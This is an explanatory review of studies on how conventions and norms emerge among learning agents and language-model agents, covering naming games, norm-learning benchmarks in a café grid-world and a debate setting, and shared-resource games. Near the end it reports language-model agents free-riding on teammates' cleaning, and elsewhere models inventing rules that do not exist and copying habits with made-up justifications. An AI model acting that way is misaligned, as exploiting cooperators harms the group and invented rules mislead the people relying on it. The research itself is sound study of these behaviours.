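The cleaning duty is useful, but a ban on moving while facing east helps nobody, and the bans on moving when the river is filthy could keep cleaners away from it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the norm-violation cost helps such rules persist, and they expect better norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which norms they obey.

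To show whether the learners agreed, they plot two averages of the learners' beliefs. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the three beliefs divided by three. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, so a single doubter keeps it low:

| Beliefs of the three agents | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
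| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the experiment, the arithmetic mean rose gradually as belief in the norms grew among some agents. The geometric mean eventually rose sharply, when the last doubters were convinced. Some of this sharpness comes from the measure itself. In the table, each newly convinced agent adds 0.30 to the arithmetic mean, but adds 0.08, then 0.22, then 0.59 to the geometric mean.

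The plot includes only the five leading norms among those whose final belief was at least 0.95, so it was almost certain to show convergence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also report no comparison with learners that don't assume norms are shared. The experiment shows that agents with this assumption can settle on common rules, but not how much the assumption contributed.

### Six agents and their replacements

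A convention lasts longer than its first followers only if newcomers learn it in time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents, two of each of three appearances. Three of the agents knew the norms at the start. All had the same lifespan but started at staggered ages. When one died, a child with the same appearance but no knowledge of the norms took its place. With a lifespan of 50 steps, an agent was replaced about every 8 steps.

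The ban on picking where apples are sparse survived even at that pace. Obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps and one died only every 100 steps. The whole group forgot them, including agents that had once complied.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had not expected this, because a single newcomer had earlier learned most obligations within 300 steps. One reason they suggest is that a child could learn the prohibition from all five other agents, while a young cleaner could learn the cleaner's duty only from the one other cleaner. Another is that obligations gave fewer chances to learn, since nobody has to clean while the river is clean enough.

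Sampling may have added to the problem, since it can make an agent abandon a duty halfway through. If an agent has to draw the duty twice to finish it, a parent that is 90% sure of the duty finishes 81% of the time, a child that is 70% sure finishes 49%, and a grandchild that is 50% sure finishes 25%. Each generation therefore sets a worse example than the last. The experienced agents in the earlier experiment were certain of the norms, so sampling didn't make them abandon their duties. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not rerun the experiment without the repeated sampling, so the size of its effect is unknown.

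### Why a shared language is easier to learn

Newcomers also learn faster when the established members agree with one another. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to play a game in which a speaker and a listener look at the same objects. The speaker utters one of 100 symbols, and the listener has to point to the object the speaker means. After each round, both agents learn from the outcome, and the listener also learns to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. Each agent has its own network and takes turns speaking and listening.

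Toquebiau and colleagues measured conventionality as the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene. They compared their groups with groups in which half the agents always spoke and half always listened. With pictures of celebrities and ten agents, the results were:

| Group | Successful rounds | Conventionality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents alternate roles and imitate | 97% | 83% |
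| Agents alternate roles without imitating | 99% | 68% |
| Fixed roles, with imitation | 86% | 19% |
| Fixed roles, without imitation | 89% | 14% |

Agents with fixed roles as speakers or listeners communicated fairly well without a common language, because each listener learned every speaker's private vocabulary. A high success rate between pairs is therefore weak evidence of a shared convention. When agents switch roles, what they learn as listeners also shapes how they speak, so successful symbols spread.

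The researchers then added a newcomer to groups of 100 agents whose languages varied in how conventional they were, and measured how long the newcomer took to understand the others in 95% of rounds. On average, this took about 10,000 rounds when the group had learned without imitation and fewer than 5,000 when imitation had been strongest. The more conventional groups also used fewer symbols, so their newcomers had less to learn as well as more consistent teachers. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

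### Language models playing the naming game

In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery and colleagues had groups of language-model agents play a version of the naming game. In most of their experiments, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose from the same ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the choices and results from its last five meetings. Its instructions described a two-player game and never mentioned a group, so it had no reason to aim for group-wide agreement.

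Groups of each of the four models converged on a single letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 groups did so by about the fifteenth population-wide round, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 groups also agreed when they had up to 200 members and when they could choose from all 26 letters. Larger groups needed about as many rounds as smaller ones.

#### A preference that no single agent has

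Some letters won more often than others. With the whole alphabet available this was easy to explain, because individual Llama 3 agents strongly preferred A from the start, and A always won. But groups could also favour a letter when their members had no measurable preference at first. The researchers tested this with only two letters, Q and M, and ran 40 groups of each model:

| Model | Groups that settled on M | Groups that settled on Q |
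| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 |

Claude's split could easily be luck, since a fair coin would produce one at least as uneven about 8% of the time, but the Llama results could not be. A small initial preference can also decide the outcome in the naming game, so the lack of a significant preference doesn't rule this explanation out. But it doesn't fit Llama 3, whose agents chose M in slightly less than half of their first moves (2,435 of 5,000) and still settled on it every time.

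The preference appears once agents have something to remember. A Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated a letter after a success and switched after a failure (when its partner had played the other letter), whichever letter it had played. But after failing with M and then Q, it chose M next 85% of the time, whereas after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the most likely histories, the probability of choosing M was 51% in the first meeting, 49% in the second and 56% in the third. Each extra choice of M then made other agents more likely to succeed with M, which is how a slight preference could decide all 40 runs.

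#### How many dissenters it takes

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always played the other one. The table shows the smallest number of these agents that got the whole group to switch.

| Model | Group size | To overturn agreement on M | To overturn agreement on Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
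| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any dissenters. Groups with fewer dissenters than these thresholds ended up in a mixed state. Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models give a range from 10% to 40%.

The 2% figure is striking but rests on little data. It represents one agent in a group of 48 and comes from three runs in which agents remembered only three meetings. The other models had ten runs per condition and a memory of five meetings. The differences within each model are more informative because they show that a convention's stability depends on which letter the group has settled on as well as how many agents follow it.

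### Did the models already know the answer?

A language model's training data probably includes material on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may therefore be reproducing published results. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many, though fewer, predicted that play would converge on one choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues had also replaced the letters with random strings, but this would not hide the structure of the game.

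Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code includes the naming game's rule that agents keep only the last matched word. They consider it trivial that agents then go on using that word.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and explains agreement only within a pair. In the village example, Ann and Bob agree on pim while Cat and Dan agree on tak. If all four kept the word they first agreed on, the group would stay divided. The puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different words come to share one.

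They also argue that leakage does not explain the results. When asked whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. They advised locking in the first successful choice, which would block agreement in a larger group. A memorised script for reaching consensus also could not explain why a few dissenters can overturn a consensus, or why Llama 3.1 groups drop Q without any dissenters.

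The reply convincingly counters the idea that the models were following a script for the whole group, and Saab and Abdallah provide further evidence. They ran naming games with made-up labels on five models, and none of 45 groups ended in agreement when agents could not see their earlier meetings. A model that already knew the "right" label would not have needed to see those meetings.

But the models could still have learned a local rule from their training data, such as repeating a success and switching after a failure. The reply doesn't rule this out, and such a rule might be enough to produce a convention when applied across many pairs. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that an agent might infer from prior knowledge that repeating a success is sensible, and see no problem with that. The rule's origin hardly matters to someone designing a system of language-model agents, since the group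 will form conventions either way. It matters more to someone studying how human conventions began, because the agents may have learned their rule from people who already had conventions.

Both sides also rely on asking models about the game, but a model's answers may not reflect how it plays. Barrie and Törnberg think a proper test would need a game the model has never seen, or strict control over its training data. They point out that people present a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

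### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other, but members of real groups meet some people and not others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which each agent had exactly three neighbours. The four networks they call decentralized had short paths between agents and little clustering, while the four they call centralized had tighter clusters or longer paths. Agents remembered their last two, five or ten meetings and chose from ten letters.

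The table shows how many meetings it took for the number of letters in use to settle near its final level, which could be more than one, and the share of meetings that succeeded at the end.

| Network | Meetings remembered | Meetings until settled | Success at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decentralized | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralized | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralized | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
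| Centralized | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

A longer memory made the decentralized groups settle more slowly and the centralized groups much faster. But clusters within the centralized groups settled on different letters, and a long memory made each cluster's choice harder to change. In both kinds of network, a longer memory left more letters in use.

These divisions are easy to miss if one looks only at pairs. A network like this has 24 links. If two clusters of eight agents each use their own letter and have only two links between them, the other 22 links still join agents that agree, so about 92% of meetings would succeed even though the group is split in half. The agents at the ends of the two bridging links would have the most trouble, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents in bridging positions succeeded less often than others in the same network.

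They also compared two explanations of how the agents chose. Under the first, an agent expects its next partner to do what recent partners did, and picks the best response. Under the second, it repeats whatever has paid off best for itself. Suppose an agent has played P five times, and its partners played P twice and J three times. Under the first explanation it would choose J, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, against 10 for P. Under the second it would choose P, which has earned it 10 points per meeting, because it has never tried J. The first explanation fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length. This suggests that the agents were predicting others' behaviour in a very simple way that doesn't require attributing goals to them.

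#### Meeting only people like oneself

Saab and Abdallah let the network change during the game. They ran groups of ten agents for 200 rounds, using models with 1.1 to 32 billion parameters. Before each round they measured how likely each agent had been to choose each label, and one of their pairing rules matched agents with similar preferences.

Under the similarity rule, none of the 126 groups with memory that used the largest model ever reached full agreement, although every agent had a partner in every round. Under each of the other pairing rules, all 18 comparable groups agreed and stayed in agreement. Once a group has split into two camps, the similarity rule stops the camps from meeting, so agents don't see the evidence that might lead them to switch.

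But meeting agents that use a different label does not always help a group agree. In one mixed group, agents running the model Yi had about a thousand chances to adopt a label from agents running a different model, and did so only 1.5% to 3.0% of the time. Groups of only Yi agents usually agreed easily.

Groups that reached agreement did not always keep it. With memory and without the similarity rule, all 72 groups of a 14-billion-parameter model reached full agreement at some point, but all later lost it, and none kept it throughout the last 20 rounds. Among 72 groups of the 32-billion-parameter version, only three ever lost agreement, and all 72 ended in agreement. The smaller model gave too much weight to its latest meeting. When two earlier partners in its memory had used one label and the most recent partner had used another, it favoured the most recent label in 92% of tests, compared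 with 25% for the larger model. This bias probably explains only part of the difference, since groups recovered when the researchers introduced a single conflicting memory.

Agreement is also a poor sign that a group has chosen well. When Saab and Abdallah replaced the labels with answers to difficult exam questions, groups with random pairing agreed on the correct answer in 14% of runs and on the same wrong answer in 28%. Under the similarity rule, these figures fell to 8% and 18%, but individual agents were right about as often. More contact spread wrong answers as well as right ones, much as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners spread useless rules along with the duty to clean.

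### A shared habit or a norm?

As with the villagers and the apple tree, a convention differs from a norm in how others respond when somebody breaks it. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments, dissenters broke an established convention at every meeting. Both players lost 50 points for each mismatch, but the rules of the game imposed that loss, and no agent could choose to punish another. The other agents either kept to the convention or adopted the dissenters' choice. By the definitions used here, these groups had a convention rather than a norm. The agreements in the network experiments and Toquebiau and colleagues' shared vocabularies are also conventions.

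Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's three learners came closer to a norm. They sorted acts into compliant and forbidden, expected the others to use the same rules, and incurred an internal penalty for their own violations. In Bicchieri's terms, they had empirical expectations but no beliefs about what the others expected of them. When one learner broke a rule, the others only became less sure that the rule existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions in later work, for example by letting agents take a thief's apples in retaliation or learn a further norm that obliges them to punish violators.

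None of these experiments therefore produced a norm that members enforced on one another. The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry-growing experiment did enforce a norm, but only with a built-in reward for punishing the behavior that the group punished.

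## Language-model agents entering a community with unknown norms

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about human norms. A model that waits its turn in a simulated shop may be repeating what it learned about queues from that text. To test whether a model can learn a norm from the agents around it, researchers need one that could not have appeared in its training data.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call this ability normative competence, which they define as detecting social sanctions, working out which behaviour caused them and adjusting future behaviour accordingly. Two studies from late 2026, *NormGym* and *Reading the Room*, both co-authored by Gillian Hadfield, test language models for it. The norms in these studies are arbitrary, like the silly rules described earlier, so a model can't infer them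 from what would be useful.

### A café with a hidden rule

In *NormGym*, a newcomer joins five to nine background agents in a grid-world café. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, each worth 10 points. It loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for breaking the norm, so a single violation cancels the reward for both goals. Agents wear orange, green or blue, and some norms depend on the colour. The environment doesn't block violations, but an agent that breaks the norm is marked for one step with a red cross that everyone can see.

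The learning period lasts 200 steps. At each step the model chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. All the background agents obey the norm except one, which gives the newcomer some violations to learn from. The researchers then freeze the model's last guess and test it in new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a bank or a library. In each test the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so an agent that only pursues its goals will fail.

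The 50 norms fall into four families. The table shows the percentage of café tests in which the newcomer reached both goals without a violation.

| Family | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access (12 norms) | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 |
| Procedure (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 |
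| Coordination (16) | The queue goes one step left, then straight back | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 |
| Allocation (11) | Orange leaves by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 |
| All | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 |

The tasks themselves were easy, and Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, often by breaking the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than being unable to follow it. The models applied what they had learned fairly well in unfamiliar places, where Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.7%. Four small open-weight models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. The differences between families are less reliable than the overall scores because each model had only one learning period per norm.

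The human score of 88.0% counts only the best result for each norm, rather than the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. If every person had a 41% chance of succeeding on any norm, at least one of four people would succeed on about 88% of the norms. The score was meant to show that people can solve the tasks, and it does, but it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than Claude Opus 5.

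Anthropic and OpenAI now have newer models than the ones in the table, so these scores don't mark the limit of what language models can do.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of the correct norm, even though the models kept breaking it and being penalized.

Models improved their guesses about the norm most after breaking it themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after others complied. By contrast, most people in the study said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

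In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another colour group. Between steps 40 and 96 it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it revised this belief only when it received a penalty itself.

Every violation in *NormGym* brings an immediate red cross, so one unpunished move was enough to disprove the belief. The model was told what a red cross means, but not that every violation gets one. Even assuming that half of all violations go unpunished, though, ten unpunished moves should have cut the odds of its belief by a factor of about 1,000.

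The way the researchers presented the evidence may account for part of this pattern. The newcomer's written memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it was penalized. It lists every agent's position but only the newcomer's own penalties. Another agent's red cross appears in the image for one step and then leaves no record unless the model mentioned it in its reasoning. This could explain why the models learned so little from others' violations. It is a weaker explanation for the 173 moves, since about three of them happened at every step.

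The models also inferred norms that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were unsupported additions and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case, it correctly inferred that the queue bends to the left but added a compulsory exit route and several no-go areas. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian newcomer had a similar problem. An agent that infers too many rules may still avoid breaking the real one, so its success rate can overstate how accurately it has inferred the norms.

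### Practice on other norms

To find out whether training can teach the general skill, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried four exercises. The table shows the model's accuracy on each exercise before and after training, and how often the trained model succeeded in the full café task.

| Exercise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success in the café |
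| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted move | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The untrained model never succeeded in the café, and the best result was success in only 7 of 51 episodes (13.7%). Better navigation can't explain all of this improvement, because practice in choosing moves raised the share of goals the model reached by nearly as much but led to just one success.

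Training made the model much better at every exercise, including on norms it hadn't practised. But in the café it still hardly revised its guesses after watching other agents. These results come from one small model, with one training run per exercise and norm family, so a larger model might gain more.

### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In *Reading the Room*, agents converse instead of moving. A newcomer running a small model, Gemma 3 4B, discusses 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with two background agents running GPT-5 nano. The background agents follow one of 48 hidden norms about how to write messages, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs or replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal".

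If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the other two agents share their reasoning with it, which helps it answer more questions correctly. If not, they reply only "No response." Nobody explains what the newcomer did wrong. At first the newcomer mostly watches them, and it takes part more often as the debates go on.

The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It seldom followed the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. They conclude that memory is not enough and that an agent needs a separate component for learning norms, which they call a normative module.

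The comparison doesn't quite support this conclusion, because nobody told the memory-only newcomer that there was a norm. Its instructions encourage it to debate, and to find constructive ways of restarting the discussion if the others won't engage. A newcomer that took "No response." as a sign of boredom and tried to restart the discussion would have been following these instructions. But the modules' prompts either mention a hidden norm or tell the model to match the way the others write. A fairer test would add one sentence to the memory-only newcomer's instructions, saying that the group has a norm.

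### Four ways to learn the norm

Each module edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it:

- Direct Edit gives a language model some of the background agents' past conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit first summarises the norm in a sentence or two, based on such conversations. It then edits the draft to fit the summary.
- Contrastive compares the background agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal. It looks for the simplest rule that separates the two, checks this rule against later debates, and edits the draft to follow it.
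- Theory of Mind starts by noting how the background agents' messages differ from the newcomer's. It writes down its own belief about the norm and what it is still unsure of. For each background agent, it then estimates what that agent takes the norm to be and how strongly the agent is teaching or enforcing it. Finally it combines these estimates into a revised rule and edits the draft.

Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit varied widely by model, following the norm 6% of the time with Qwen3 8B, 12% with GPT-5 nano and 63% with Gemma 4 31B. If the method's summary is wrong, every later edit is wrong too.

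Contrastive learned some norms well but never followed others. With Qwen3 8B, its compliance was 79% for a norm requiring a star symbol and 0% for one requiring a star emoji. This may be because its editing instructions forbid special characters, which would make many of the emoji norms hard to follow even after the module had identified them.

The theory-of-mind module was particularly good with symbols. In a separate test on six norms with Qwen3 8B, it followed the norm 20% of the time, compared with 2% for Infer + Edit. This may not show that theory of mind helps an agent learn norms, because the two modules also differ in other ways. The theory-of-mind prompts mention that the norm may involve required words, symbols or formatting, while the Infer + Edit prompts do not. The theory-of-mind module also calls the language model five times per update instead of once.

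The module also has little chance to model individual minds, because it receives the background agents' messages without the speakers' names. Adding a further layer, in which the module estimates what each background agent thinks of the newcomer, raised the average score from 20.0% to 21.1%, a negligible change given how much scores varied between norms.

Some failures had little to do with learning, since a model may have learned that it has to write "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Norms that required using a word an exact number of times averaged 17%, while those that set only a minimum averaged 42%. Norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase were the easiest, averaging 61%. Two norms with the same structure also produced very different results. When the norm was to begin messages with "gramblix", Qwen3 8B using Direct Edit did so 62% of the time, but when the required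 word was "zorbax", it did so only 2% of the time.

### Copying habits along with the norm

Over-imitation is psychologists' term for copying behaviour that is neither required nor useful. To test for it, the researchers gave individual background agents habits that the group did not enforce. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt in messages, and the habits were to include a star, the word "side" or the made-up word "velmish". The theory-of-mind module inferred that every message must contain all four. It also generated false explanations of their purpose, such as that stars marked secondary points.

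In general, newcomers that followed the norm better also copied the habits more. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which are designed to use the refusals, copied the habits somewhat less than Infer + Edit.

Copying can be a sensible strategy when it carries no penalty. Suppose a newcomer has narrowed the norm down to four possible markers. If it uses all four, it is sure to get in, whereas picking one at random works a quarter of the time. But it never learns which marker it needs. To find out, it would have to leave one out and see whether community members still reply.

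The newcomer could also have learned a lot just by watching. Both background agents follow the norm in every message, while a habit belongs to only one of them, so a marker that appears in only one agent's messages can't be the norm.

The researchers then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the background agents habits that took many words to copy, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. A sonnet would use up about half the limit. Both the newcomer and its module had been given the limit, so a selective imitator should have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm.

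The newcomer instead answered fewer questions correctly and followed the norm less often with nearly every combination of module and model. Both measures fell by more than half even with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. The researchers conclude that the models were copying indiscriminately all along. But the drop is indirect evidence, because a small emoji is also harder to notice in a transcript full of sonnets.

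### How children imitate

Children over-imitate too, and this can indicate normative competence. *Reading the Room* cites research suggesting that children copy pointless actions because they take the actions to be norms. Children also imitate selectively. In a 2016 study, Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers copied unnecessary actions less when copying left them materially worse off. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, children react negatively to norm violators by two or three, and by six they may give something up to punish selfishness.

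The contrast between the children and the models is suggestive, but their tasks were different. The children had to decide whether an unnecessary action was worth copying. The newcomer in the debate had to pick out one enforced norm from several habits, then follow it and give its answer within 200 words. A model could fail because it can't tell norms from habits, or because it is bad at keeping to a word limit.

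### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The result of *NormGym*'s own test with distracting habits, described earlier, looks more favourable because GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as before on six of the eight norms.

The models and norms were not comparable. The café study tested one of the strongest models available, on norms it had already handled perfectly. Most of the models in the debates were smaller, and they often failed to follow the norm even without distracting habits. A model that has already found a good explanation for the sanctions has less reason to look for others.

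The sanctions in the café are also more informative. A red cross shows which agent broke the norm and when, and an agent makes only one move at a time. A refusal in the debate applies to a whole message, so the problem could be any word, symbol or paragraph break in it. Copying is also easier in the debate, where adding an emoji takes almost no effort. In the café, an agent that pauses after every move takes nearly twice as long to reach its goal.

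Finally, in the debates the researchers measured how often the newcomer copied a habit, while in the café they mainly checked whether it reached its goals without breaking the norm. An agent in the café could therefore copy harmless pauses and still get a perfect score. The model never named the habit as the main norm, which is better evidence than its score that it wasn't just imitating. But the unsupported rules in Claude Opus 5's guesses suggest that models in the café also had trouble separating norms from other regularities.

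Models in the café learned almost nothing from others' compliance, while those in the debates readily copied compliant behaviour. The type of norm probably explains much of this difference. Most of the debate norms require something visible, so a compliant message contains the emoji or word that the newcomer needs. Many café norms are prohibitions, such as a ban on the left door. An agent that obeys this ban walks to another door, and to infer the ban, an observer has to work out that the left door would have been quicker.

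### Appropriateness as completing a pattern

Joel Leibo and colleagues question whether people need to work out norms in this way. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, which develops their earlier *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they represent a person as a language model that continues a familiar pattern. The person implicitly answers what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation, and then does it.

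In their example, a woman named Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have a similar effect, but she would recall it in many more situations.

Alice does not have to maximise a reward in this account. Leibo and colleagues regard even carefully weighing costs and benefits as a practice that people learn to consider appropriate on certain occasions. They treat a sanction as information, and their formal definition requires it to reverse which of two actions is more likely. If a passer-by would take a neighbour's apple 70% of the time, but only 20% of the time after hearing a villager call apple thieves a disgrace, the remark is a sanction. A norm is then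 behaviour encouraged by a widely shared pattern of such sanctions.

The theory fits some of the results well. We would expect an agent that continues patterns to copy stars along with lightning bolts, and to find "gramblix" easier than "zorbax" for reasons unrelated to the rule's logic.

The theory fits other findings less well. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing sanctions. The café provides a test because its newcomers are language models, which is what the theory assumes people are. They learned mainly from sanctions on themselves and much less from sanctions on others.

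But the theory is about adults in a culture they know. It distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state and hold in memory, from implicit norms, which they absorb through repetition until following them is automatic. A newcomer that has only 200 steps and whose network doesn't change can learn only explicit norms. The fine-tuning experiment didn't test implicit learning either, because it trained the model on different norms from those in the test.

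Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains the same facts as reward-based theories while making fewer assumptions. They point out that researchers must choose the payoffs in reward-based models, and that small changes to these payoffs can reverse the results. Köster and colleagues' berry experiment, for instance, depends on a 15-point bonus for punishing. Whether their theory makes fewer assumptions is debatable, because a language model replaces a handful of payoffs with billions of learned parameters and a large part of a culture's writing. The model also starts with much of the knowledge about norms whose origin other researchers want to explain. Leibo and colleagues accept that their approach explains less about how culture first arose.

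### Normative competence as a research aim

The essay by Hadfield and colleagues starts from the opposite assumption, that agents pursue their own interests and avoid what others reliably punish. It defines a formal measure of normative competence over all the communities an agent might enter, each with its own rules and ways of enforcing them. The agent is competent to within ε if, across these communities, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knows the rules from the start. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 44.0% and the 90.7% it reached when it knew the norm is a rough measure of this kind.

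The gap can't always shrink to zero. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it, even a perfect learner has to break it once, which loses 20 points in the café. An agent that learns from other people's violations avoids this loss, so the models' failure to use such evidence is a serious weakness.

Hadfield and colleagues list five capabilities that a competent agent needs:

- noticing sanctions and attributing them to the right behaviour
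- predicting how others would judge an action before taking it
- learning what sanctions have in common across communities
- finding out who or what can settle a doubtful case, and asking
- telling the person it works for what breaking a norm is likely to cost, and distinguishing deliberate violations from mistakes

The two studies mostly test the first two. The fine-tuning experiment tests the third on a small scale, and its result is largely negative. Newcomers in the café can't ask anyone about the rules, as many people would do first in a new job, and they have no one to report to.

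The essay also separates competence from compliance. A competent agent achieves its goals without being punished much, while a compliant agent follows the group's rules even when nobody would punish a violation. Hadfield and colleagues propose measuring compliance by counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits than the group's established members do, including acts that go unpunished. The café can't test for compliance in this sense, because every violation there brings a penalty.

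In a talk, *Alignment is social*, Hadfield argues that human groups coordinate on shared judgements about what is acceptable, so it is a mistake to think of alignment as putting people's preferences into a model. Those judgements change, so an agent would need a way to look them up. The essay proposes "model specification institutions", in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down a community's standards and illustrate them with examples. An agent could query a service about difficult cases while it works. For instance, a purchasing agent might ask whether it may drop a supplier because a local politician wants it to.

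GPT-5.6 Sol's high score when it knew the norm suggests that such a service could help a lot, at least with norms that someone can state clearly. Hadfield and colleagues don't expect it to replace competence, because written rules always leave gaps and an agent still has to predict how people will react. Many everyday norms would also never reach an assembly or a jury. A care home might publish its rules on medication, but a new robot would probably still have to learn from the residents which armchair belongs to whom.

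## Language-model groups managing shared resources

In *NormGym* and *Reading the Room*, newcomers joined groups that already had a norm. When every member of a group is a language model and nobody has set a norm, the members have to work out how to share a resource themselves.

OpenSocialJax is a recent test of this. Its worlds, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, are versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues reported results for eight models, each playing in a team of five copies of itself. The agents kept notes between the five trials but could not communicate or see one another's scores. Guo and colleagues told each agent that only the apples it ate itself would count for it, so an agent that left the cleaning to others was pursuing the goal it had been given. The experiment therefore shows whether agents with selfish goals can sustain a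 resource, but provides little evidence about how selfish the models are by default.

### Expecting others to clean

Almost every team did better in its second OpenCleanup trial than in its first, because the agents had learned to make the cleaning tools. But in nearly every team, fewer and fewer agents cleaned after that. Guo and colleagues compared total cleaning and returns in the second and fifth trials to tell whether this was free-riding or division of labour.

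| Teams | Total cleaning | Returns | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Stayed high | Held steady or rose | Division of labour |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fell | Fell | Free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Fell slightly | Fell | Unclear |

The eighth model, the small Qwen3.5-4B, cleaned more over time because it was still learning to use the tools.

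The agents' notes show how free-riding developed. After the second trial, one GPT-6-Luna agent wrote that it had eaten 39 apples "without firing or entering the river" and could rely on the others to clean. One of its teammates had cleared 49 squares of waste, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and eaten nothing. The first agent had understood its teammates correctly. It had seen 25 squares cleared, and if the others would clean anyway, it would get more apples by staying in the orchard. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where an agent that correctly predicts cooperation does best by exploiting it.

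An agent's prediction that others will clean stops being true once the others reason the same way, which is likely when they are copies of the same model. A GPT-6-Sol agent ate 10 apples in its first trial and 15 in its second without clearing any waste. It planned to let three teammates clean while it harvested. At step 116 of the third trial, it noted that no apples were in sight and that all four other agents were in the orchard too. It then set off to check the river. The agent had predicted its teammates' actions from their past behavior, without considering that they might be making predictions about it.

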